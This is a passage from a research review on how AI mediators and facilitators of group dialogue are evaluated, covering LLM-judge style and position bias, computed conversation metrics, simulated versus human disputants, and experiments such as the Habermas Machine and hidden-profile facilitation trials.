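*Style over Substance*, by Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, compared the judgements of recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, with human judgements of multi-party social dialogue. The kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, were about 0.11 to 0.17. On a balanced two-way choice, a model with kappas in this range would agree with people about 55% to 59% of the time.

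Low agreement could also come from the people. If they had no shared idea of what makes a group conversation good, no judge could match them. But on a balanced two-way choice, a perfect judge would get a kappa as low as 0.17 only if people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.17 or less. If they agreed more than that, the judges caused at least some of the disagreement.

Samanta and colleagues ran controlled tests on the language-model judges. They used ablations, which remove or change one part of the input to see what difference it makes, and stress tests, which make a flaw extreme. The judges could detect extreme topic drift, so they weren't ignoring the content entirely. But they preferred lines written in the style of an AI assistant to natural dialogue. The researchers conclude that the judges act as "style classifiers" and miss whether the turns of a conversation fit together. Random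 disagreement among people can't easily explain such a consistent preference.

In the budget quarrel, Ruth might respond to Tomas's accusation in either of these invented ways:

| Ruth's reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Not fair, Tomas. She asked for that reserve back in March." | Answers Tomas, defends Imke and adds a fact |
| "I hear that everyone has valid concerns. Perhaps we could explore a solution that works for all of us." | Would fit almost any quarrel |

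A judge that rewards assistant style would score the second reply higher. A tester could check for this by rewriting the first reply in the style of the second while keeping its content. If the verdict changed, the judge was responding to the style. The tester could also shuffle the order of the turns, which keeps the style of every line but makes the conversation incoherent. If the judge still gave a high score, it wasn't taking into account how the turns relate to each other.

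In a real example from *MPCEval*, a group has to decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, and a participant called Tiger suggests turning all the odd and even numbers. The next human message is "hm why the odd numbers". G-Eval, a method that uses a language model as the judge, scored this message 1.0 for engagement and a polished, model-written alternative 2.7. Zhang and colleagues consider the two messages comparably novel and relevant. A short question about what Tiger just said is a fully engaged reply, even though it doesn't explain the correct solution to the puzzle, as the model-written message does.

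This preference is a particular problem for tests of mediation, because mediators often sound like AI assistants. It may partly explain why GPT-4.1 rated nearly all of ProMediate's interventions highly.

### An audit of 21 judges

The largest audit of LLM judges found more favourable results, but it included no group conversations. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the judge has to pick which of two AI assistants' answers human experts preferred. On JudgeBench, it has to pick the objectively correct answer, and on RewardBench, the answer that the benchmark's human labels mark as better.

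On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to agreement by chance, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the three possible answers (first, second or tie) are about equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.77.

Most of the gap seems to come from comparisons that people called ties, which the percentage leaves out and kappa apparently includes. If the three possible answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all comparisons. The judges therefore seem to do well when people see a clear winner and badly when they don't. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) similarly found that older judges picked a winner about as often when people's preferences were split as when people agreed. If two versions of a group conversation are about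 equally good, a judge that rarely declares a tie has to choose on some other basis, which may well be style.

The audit also shows that a judge can be consistent but biased. Qwen3-8B gave nearly identical verdicts when it repeated the same comparisons, with a reliability of 0.99, but it favoured one of the two positions 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same problem to a lesser degree, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias.

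Swapping the order deals with position bias but not with a preference for assistant style, because the style moves with the conversation.

Norman and colleagues also found almost no preference for longer answers. This can be consistent with *Style over Substance*, because length is only one aspect of style. MT-Bench compares one assistant's answer with another's, so a judge's preference for assistants over ordinary people would not affect the results. This may help explain why judges do better on MT-Bench than on group dialogue.

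Whether a question has a correct answer or asks for a preference matters a lot, at least for strong judges. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and 0.88 on JudgeBench, which uses objectively correct answers. But an objective question doesn't help a judge that can't work out the answer. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.47 on MT-Bench to 0.28 on JudgeBench, and from 5th place to 20th.

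A judge that works well on one kind of material therefore needs to be tested again on group conversations. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, swapping the order, repeating each judgment at least three times and using at least two different benchmarks. The sample also has to be large enough, because with 50 pairs of conversations the margin of error on the agreement rate is about 14 percentage points. Distinguishing 56% agreement from guessing takes about 270 pairs.

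### Are the human ratings a good standard?

All these comparisons treat human ratings as the correct answer. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (NeurIPS, 2025) that this is often unjustified. They distinguish validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to, from reliability, which is whether it gives stable results. Researchers usually defend a judge's validity by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings, but this is only useful if the human ratings are valid themselves.

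They give an example from SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings that researchers often use to validate judges. The human annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5, using a written definition. Of three later studies that tested LLM judges on fluency, one used that definition, one used its own, and one gave none. The studies also used different scales, including 1 to 3 and 1 to 100.

If researchers can't use "fluency" consistently, they will have more trouble with "a better group conversation", which one rater may judge by its outcome and another by its tone. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that model judges often depart from the prompt's definition of a criterion and mix up separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. A judge given a rubric for fairness might therefore give high marks for politeness.

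A judge can also agree with human labels by relying on shortcuts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that scoring rules that ignored the property being judged still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, so a judge with 60% agreement may not be measuring that property.

Participants' own reports are a better standard for some questions, such as how satisfied the parties are. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) compares LLM judges' assessments with participants' reports of how successful the conversation was.

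Adding judges isn't a reliable solution. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) found that when several judges discussed a text and agreed on its scores, those scores matched human ones less well than a single judge's did. Giving the judges different roles seems to have been the main cause.

A judge from a different company than the tested agent can still be biased. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) put four judges' scores on a common scale and compared each judge with the average of the other three. The judges favoured some other companies' models and marked others down. Reporting each judge's scores separately would at least show how much the ranking of agents depends on the judge.

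### Why narrow questions are easier

Suppose the budget quarrel can end in two ways. In the first, Ruth and Tomas quickly and politely split the money while Imke stays silent. In the second, all three argue for half an hour, then agree on smaller sums and a reserve.

A judge can answer "Did Imke accept the split?" by finding what she said last about the money. The style of the other messages is irrelevant, and most readers would give the same answer. The question "Which conversation went better?" requires the judge to weigh the outcome against the tone, the fairness and the time spent. If the prompt doesn't say how much each of these counts, the judge has to choose the weights, and a preference for polite, orderly messages can make it favour the first ending.

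*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a test of spoken conversation between two parties, gives its judge narrow questions. In some tasks, the judge identifies the option the pair settled on, and a program compares it with the real candidates. In another, the judge determines whether a speaker who was avoiding a request ended up granting it. The researchers checked the judge, Claude Opus 5, against human experts on one task. It matched the experts' majority answer 89.3% of the time, while the experts matched each other 77% to 88% of the time.

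*MSI-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that talk with several people at once. The judge checks each response against two to four pass-or-fail criteria. It agreed with human annotators on 82.6% of these checks, with a kappa of 0.63. The kappa between the annotators was 0.56. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the annotators saw the judge's written evidence before they answered.

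It is possible to estimate how much better a judge could do. If human annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate on every item, and passes and failures are about equally common, a perfect judge's kappa with a single annotator would be the square root of the annotators' kappa with each other:

$$\kappa_{\text{judge}} = \sqrt{\kappa_{\text{people}}} = \sqrt{0.56} \approx 0.75.$$

The judge in *MSI-Bench* is below this limit but close to it. SoCRATES's scorer also fits the pattern. It rates agreement one topic at a time and reached a correlation of 0.82 with trained annotators.

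*MultiTalk* (2026) seems to contradict *Style over Substance*. Scores from the better of its two judges had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings of multi-party spoken conversation. The study also found a Kendall's tau of 0.76, which means that the judge and the human raters would put about 88% of pairs in the same order, far above the 55% to 59% that the kappas in *Style over Substance* suggest.

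The difference may come from the choice of conversations. The 100 samples in *MultiTalk* came from five models, 20 from each, and it is easier to tell a good speech model from a bad one than to choose between two decent conversations. Suppose a judge's errors stay the same size while the spread in quality shrinks to a quarter. A correlation of 0.85 then falls to

$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.25^2 + (1/0.85^2 - 1)}} \approx 0.37,$$

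and the judge would put only about 62% of pairs in the right order. The same judge could therefore look excellent in one study and poor in the other. Calculating the correlation separately for each of the five models would show whether this is what happened.

Narrow questions also have a drawback, because a checklist covers only what its author thought of. If the only questions are whether the parties reached a deal and stayed polite, the first ending of the budget quarrel passes. It fails only if another question is whether every party accepted the deal.

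### Scores without a judge

*MPCEval*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a program instead of a judge to compute scores from the text, and it doesn't need a reference answer. The metrics cover who speaks, what they say and whether it fits what that speaker said before. Some apply to a single next message and others to a whole conversation.

One of the simplest is normalised speaker entropy, which measures how evenly the speakers share the turns. If speaker $s$ takes a share $p_s$ of the turns and there are $n$ speakers, it is

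$$\text{NSE} = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{s} p_s \ln p_s.$$

A score of 1 means everyone speaks equally often, and 0 means one person does all the talking. If Ruth takes five of ten turns, Tomas four and Imke one, the score is 0.86. This sounds high when Imke barely takes part, so readers need to know the typical range to interpret it.

Most of the other metrics, like Reza's similarity score, use embeddings. The table shows results for groups solving the card puzzle. The last column gives the range across six models that generated whole conversations.

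| Metric | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of turns | 0.96 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Concentration of content in a few speakers | 0.25 | 0.37–0.45 |
| Distance in content from first to last message | 0.85 | 1.13–1.65 |
| Steadiness of progress | 0.87 | 0.81–1.02 |
| Consistency of each speaker's content | 0.53 | 0.86–0.95 |

People divide turns about as evenly as models do, but they divide the content more evenly. A single score would hide this difference. Zhang and colleagues also write that models progress more steadily than people, but human conversations score higher on this metric than three of the six models.

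They conclude that human conversation shouldn't be treated as a gold standard, because the models score higher on several metrics. This conclusion holds only if a higher score is better. People who solve a puzzle together ask questions, change their minds and take up each other's ideas, all of which could lower a speaker's consistency score. A consistency score of 0.95 might mean that a generated speaker keeps making the same point.

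Another metric suggests why judges might undervalue human messages. It uses a language model to calculate how predictable the next message is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human messages averaged 0.23, while those from six generation methods averaged between 0.76 and 0.92. If judges favour predictable text, they will tend to give human messages lower scores. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether predictability affects judges' scores, so this is only a possible explanation.

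The computed metrics always give the same score for the same text and settings, but this doesn't show that they measure what they are meant to. They also depend on the chosen embedding model, which may not detect whether two similar sentences agree. The experiments used models from 2024, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results provide little evidence about current ones. None of the metrics directly measures hostility or fairness, and the task success metric needs a goal defined in advance.

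Zhang and colleagues leave calibrating the metrics against human ratings to future work. Until someone does this, testers can use the metrics to describe how two group conversations differ, but they have no good basis for using them to decide which is better.

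## Do the results hold when the people in the group are real?

Most tests of mediation use language models in place of people, and these simulated parties don't behave much like real ones. In one dispute, the share of simulated conversations that ended in a walkout ranged from zero to 53%, depending on the model, compared with 13% for conversations between people. Experiments that put an AI in a group of real people have had mixed results. In two large experiments on group decisions, AI facilitators got people to share more information, but the groups made better decisions in only one of them.

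### People and models in the same dispute

*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) collects thousands of disputes between participants from over 75 countries. Experts designed the scenario to make people angry. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies in a text chat. A mediator might join this kind of quarrel, although it isn't a group conversation because it has only two parties.

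*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 of these human conversations with 250 from each of four models. One copy of the model played the buyer and another played the seller. Each copy received 15 adjectives describing its personality, and the mix of personalities roughly matched that of the human participants.

Kwon and colleagues compared language by counting certain kinds of words and measuring how closely each party echoed the other's wording. They used a classifier to score the anger in each message. They compared strategy by using GPT-4.1 to label statements by whether they appealed to interests (what someone needs), rights (rules or fairness) or power (threats and accusations), among other categories.

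For most measures, the gap between a model and people is

$$\text{Gap} = \left|\,\bar d_{\text{human, human}} - \bar d_{\text{model, human}}\right|,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance between two conversations. For echoing and the amount of anger, the gap is just the difference between the two averages. The "People" column gives the human figure for comparison, and a smaller gap means that the model is closer to people.

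| Measure | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words linked to strategy | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| Words linked to disputes | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Echoing the other's wording | 0.311 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Course of anger over time | 0.86 | 0.195 | 0.465 | 0.345 | 0.363 |
| Amount of anger | 0.286 | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.367 |
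| Mix of strategies | 0.127 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.018 |

GPT-4.1 came closest to people on both measures of anger and on echoing, and it tied with Claude on dispute words. Claude was closest on strategy, with a gap of about 14% of the typical distance between two human conversations, compared with 80% or more for the other models. Gemini was closest only on strategy words.

A model can have a small gap without behaving like people. Suppose the distance between two conversations is the squared difference between their scores, and human scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Two random human conversations then differ by $2\sigma^2$ on average. A model that always scores one standard deviation above the human average would also differ from human conversations by $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$ on average, so its gap would be zero even though its scores are always too high and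 never vary. Kwon and colleagues use other distances, but the same problem can arise with those. They did find that anger varied less among models than among people.

All four models also seemed angrier than people. GPT-4.1 expressed about 1.6 times as much anger, and Claude 2.3 times as much. Some of this difference may be classifier error. In a published example, a buyer played by Claude thanks the seller for offering to remove a review and politely asks for an apology. The message scores 0.87 for anger, almost as high as the same buyer's opening complaint (0.93). I'd want human ratings of a sample of messages before concluding that models express more anger than people do.

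### How people and models respond to an attack

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, AAAI 2026) used the same human disputes to study how the parties respond to each other. The researchers call threats, accusations and appeals to rules or fairness "competitive". Escalation here means a competitive reply to a message that wasn't competitive. The last two rows are approximate shares of all statements.

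| Behaviour | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalates | 22.7% | 10.9% | 16.5% | 41.7% |
| Answers a competitive message in kind | 34.8% | 13.1% | 26.4% | 48.8% |
| Answers a cooperative message in kind | 69.2% | 89.8% | 73.7% | 88.5% |
| States or asks about facts | 22% | 20% | 2% | 3% |
| Proposes a solution | 21% | 32% | 47% | 28% |

A simulation with GPT-4o mini would have almost twice as much escalation as the human disputes, and one with Claude would have about half as much. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the difference between them shows that the choice of model can matter a lot.

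People usually began by arguing about what had happened and made more offers later, whereas most of the models made proposals from the start. Simulated disputes could therefore be too easy to mediate, because much of a mediator's work in a real dispute is getting people to stop arguing about the past and discuss a deal.

Personality also had different effects in agents and people. In all three models, agreeable agents got worse deals, and this effect was strong. Among people, no personality trait predicted how good a deal they got.

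Kwon and colleagues conclude that neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, is the strongest predictor of strategic outcomes in people, but the evidence for this is weak. They tested ten traits (five for each party) against nine outcomes, and seven of the 90 results were significant at the 5% level, when about four or five would be expected by chance. The result for the models is much harder to dismiss. The simple explanation is that "very agreeable" in a prompt is an instruction, while a person's questionnaire score is only a rough description of them.

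This also limits what persona checks can establish. Yun and colleagues showed that SoCRATES's disputants follow instructions to be emotionally reactive, but didn't compare them with emotionally reactive people.

### Would observers choose the AI's advice?

In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues report two studies of mediation in the jersey dispute. No AI spoke to a disputant in either study, so neither can show that an AI can resolve a live dispute.

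In one study, GPT-4 read 1,782 finished human disputes message by message and rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that failed and 3.2 in those that ended in agreement, and they were higher when the parties reported more frustration. But the averages include the last messages, where the parties may already be giving up, so they partly measure whether GPT-4 can recognise a failure in progress.

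Hale and colleagues then took 20 disputes in which both GPT-4 and an untrained person had chosen to step in. They asked 106 observers, who didn't know which was which, to choose the more effective mediation. The AI won by 71 votes to 35. It also got higher ratings for its timing and its reasons.

The two-to-one preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison is with untrained mediators who had little reason to write well. They earned a bonus for stepping in when a dispute would later fail and staying out when it would succeed, and the quality of their messages didn't affect their pay. Because of how the disputes were selected, observers also never compared a remark with a decision to stay silent.

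The other study had 294 people take part in 98 live disputes, each with two disputants and an untrained human mediator. The mediators didn't help much. Disputes ended in agreement 81% of the time when the mediator spoke and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Afterwards, GPT-4o read the same disputes without the mediator's messages and marked where it would have stepped in. Hale and colleagues measured the distance between its choices and the person's as

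$$D = \sum_i \left|\sum_{j \le i} (X_j - Y_j)\right|,$$

where $X_j$ is 1 if the person spoke after message $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $Y_j$ is the same for the model. Among the mediators whose timing was most like the model's, 11% of disputes failed, compared with 29% for the other half. Disputants also felt better about the outcome and the relationship when the mediator's timing was more like the model's.

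The distance also depends on how hard the dispute is, so this result doesn't establish that the novices did better because they acted like the AI. In a calm dispute, the person and the model may both stay silent. The distance is then zero, and the dispute would probably have ended well anyway. The distance can also grow with the length of the dispute. If the model would speak once, after message 2, and the person never speaks, the distance is 9 in a dispute of ten messages and 19 in a dispute of twenty. Novices therefore tend to count as less AI-like in long, difficult disputes.

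A separate measure avoids some of this by using only the points where the novice spoke and comparing the novice's reason for stepping in with the model's. Matching reasons were also associated with fewer failures (p = 0.013). This is better evidence, but easier disputes could still explain the result. Showing the model's advice to a randomly chosen subset of novices would test whether following it helps.

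### An AI mediator in a live dispute

Hale and Gratch put an AI mediator in live disputes between human sellers and a buyer played by GPT-4o. The mediator's effect on the failure rate was unclear, but negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before the AI's remarks to 0.18 after them, on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not change significantly from before to after the human mediators' remarks.

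This result depends on GPT-4.1's emotion labels, which correlated with human ratings much better for anger (0.58) than for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The negative emotion score combines all three, and the groups didn't differ significantly on any one of them. I consider the calming effect promising but not established.

The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the untrained human mediators. When the parties cared about different issues, disputes with the AI mediator seemed to end in better deals for the two sides combined, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.056). Both kinds of mediator could see how many points each side had given to each issue, which the mediators in SoCRATES and most real mediators can't.

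### Writing a statement that a group will endorse

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on people's own political views, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and works in four steps:

1. Each member of the group privately writes an opinion.
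2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose which ones the group sees.
4. The members rank these statements and privately criticise the winner. The system then writes revised statements, and the members rank those.

In 75 groups of six, one member acted as the mediator and wrote a competing statement, with a bonus if the group preferred it. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. This modest lead applies only to first drafts, because the human mediators didn't receive any criticism. The AI's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length.

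According to the paper's summary, the AI's statements were perceived as fairer. Outside raters thought the statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but found no difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The rounds of criticism seem to have helped. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether members preferred it just because they had put more work into it, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some revised statements ignored the criticism. Members ranked the statements that used the criticism higher.

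Members' views also moved closer together after the AI-mediated process, but not after they exchanged opinions directly. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add that the revised statements tended to give minority views more weight than their share of the group. This is encouraging for someone like Imke, whose objection a majority could otherwise ignore.

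But these people exchanged messages only with the system, not with each other. Tessler and colleagues also removed questions that were likely to provoke offensive comments. The experiments are good evidence that an AI can write a compromise that people endorse, but they don't test whether it can calm a quarrel or decide when to speak.

### Does an AI facilitator improve group decisions?

In a hidden-profile task, each group member knows something the others don't, and the group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave such a task to 281 groups of five, with 1,475 participants including the human facilitators. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. Each member's own facts favoured Myloria, but all the facts together favoured Eldoron.

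Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, with instructions to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons. Other groups had an untrained human facilitator with the same instructions, some got a single message encouraging them to share information, and the rest got no help. Neither GPT-4o nor the human facilitators knew the facts about the cities.

| Result | No help | Message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
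|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts they shared favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. One likely reason is that the AI asked quiet members by name to contribute. It addressed someone directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

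Sharing more facts didn't improve the decisions. Groups with the AI chose correctly less often than groups with no help, by 8 percentage points with a margin of error of about 15, so a large benefit is unlikely in this task. In most of the AI's groups, the shared facts favoured Eldoron, but the members didn't choose it. Their choices were more closely related to what they had heard about Myloria, the city they had all preferred at the start.

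A November 2026 trial, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or argue for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It spoke only when it rated one of these actions as likely enough to help, and it had no access to the candidates' ratings.

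The share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate rose from 33% (15 of 46) without the AI to 57% (26 of 46) both when the AI wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. When the two AI conditions are combined, the increase is 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points.

The difference between the two experiments is too large to be due to chance alone. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, and arguing against an early consensus may help. But Córdova and colleagues' task was also easier in an important way. Members' own information pointed to different candidates, so they had a reason to compare what they knew, while everyone in Alsobay and colleagues' groups started with the same wrong favourite. Running both facilitators on both tasks would show how much of the improvement comes from the facilitator.

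Córdova and colleagues counted a group as successful only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the AI made unanimous votes of any kind much more likely. Some of the gain could therefore come from persuading a lone dissenter to join a majority that was already right. That would still be useful, but the same pressure could do harm when the majority is wrong. Comparing how often groups unanimously chose a wrong candidate with and without the AI would help show how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from members agreeing more readily.

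### Walking out, fatigue and grudges

Of the things that simulations may get wrong, walking out is the one with the clearest measurements. These figures come from the first comparison by Kwon and colleagues:

| Who plays both sides | Disputes ending in a walkout | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 |
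| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 11.6 |

When Claude plays the parties, no one walks out, so a mediator has no walkouts to prevent, whereas when Gemini plays them, more than half the disputes leave room for improvement. The same mediator could therefore look useless or very effective, depending on which model plays the parties.

Replacing even one person with an AI agent may change the results. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, GPT-4o played the buyer, and 53% of all disputes failed. In the live study by Hale and colleagues, people played both sides of essentially the same dispute, and about 20% failed. The experiments differed in other ways, so GPT-4o may not be responsible for the whole difference.

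People can also leave when a deal is close. In one of Hale and Gratch's disputes, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and the buyer agreed. They still disagreed about a review and an apology. The seller then refused to continue, telling the buyer, "You are making this more of a headache than it's worth."

Fatigue is much harder to find in the data. In the jersey dispute, models kept talking for more rounds than people did, possibly because people got tired, but people may also have reached a deal faster. Real participants also drop out. Córdova and colleagues had to exclude 42 groups because someone never cast a final vote, and the cause could have been boredom, annoyance or a lost connection. Dropouts can bias a comparison if a tiresome facilitator drives people away and the analysis leaves out their groups. Alsobay and colleagues compared exclusion rates across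 their four conditions and found no significant difference.

None of these experiments measured whether a grudge lasts. The buyer and seller in the jersey dispute have a reason to resent each other, but that reason comes from the scenario, and the players are strangers. Right after the dispute, Hale and colleagues asked disputants how they felt about the relationship, but didn't bring them back to see whether they would cooperate again.

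The stakes were also small, since a disputant could lose only a bonus of about $3. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people discussed views they actually held, which makes the disagreement more real, but they didn't have to live with a decision afterwards. Researchers could test lasting stakes by bringing the same people back a week later and basing part of their payment on whether both sides had kept the agreement.
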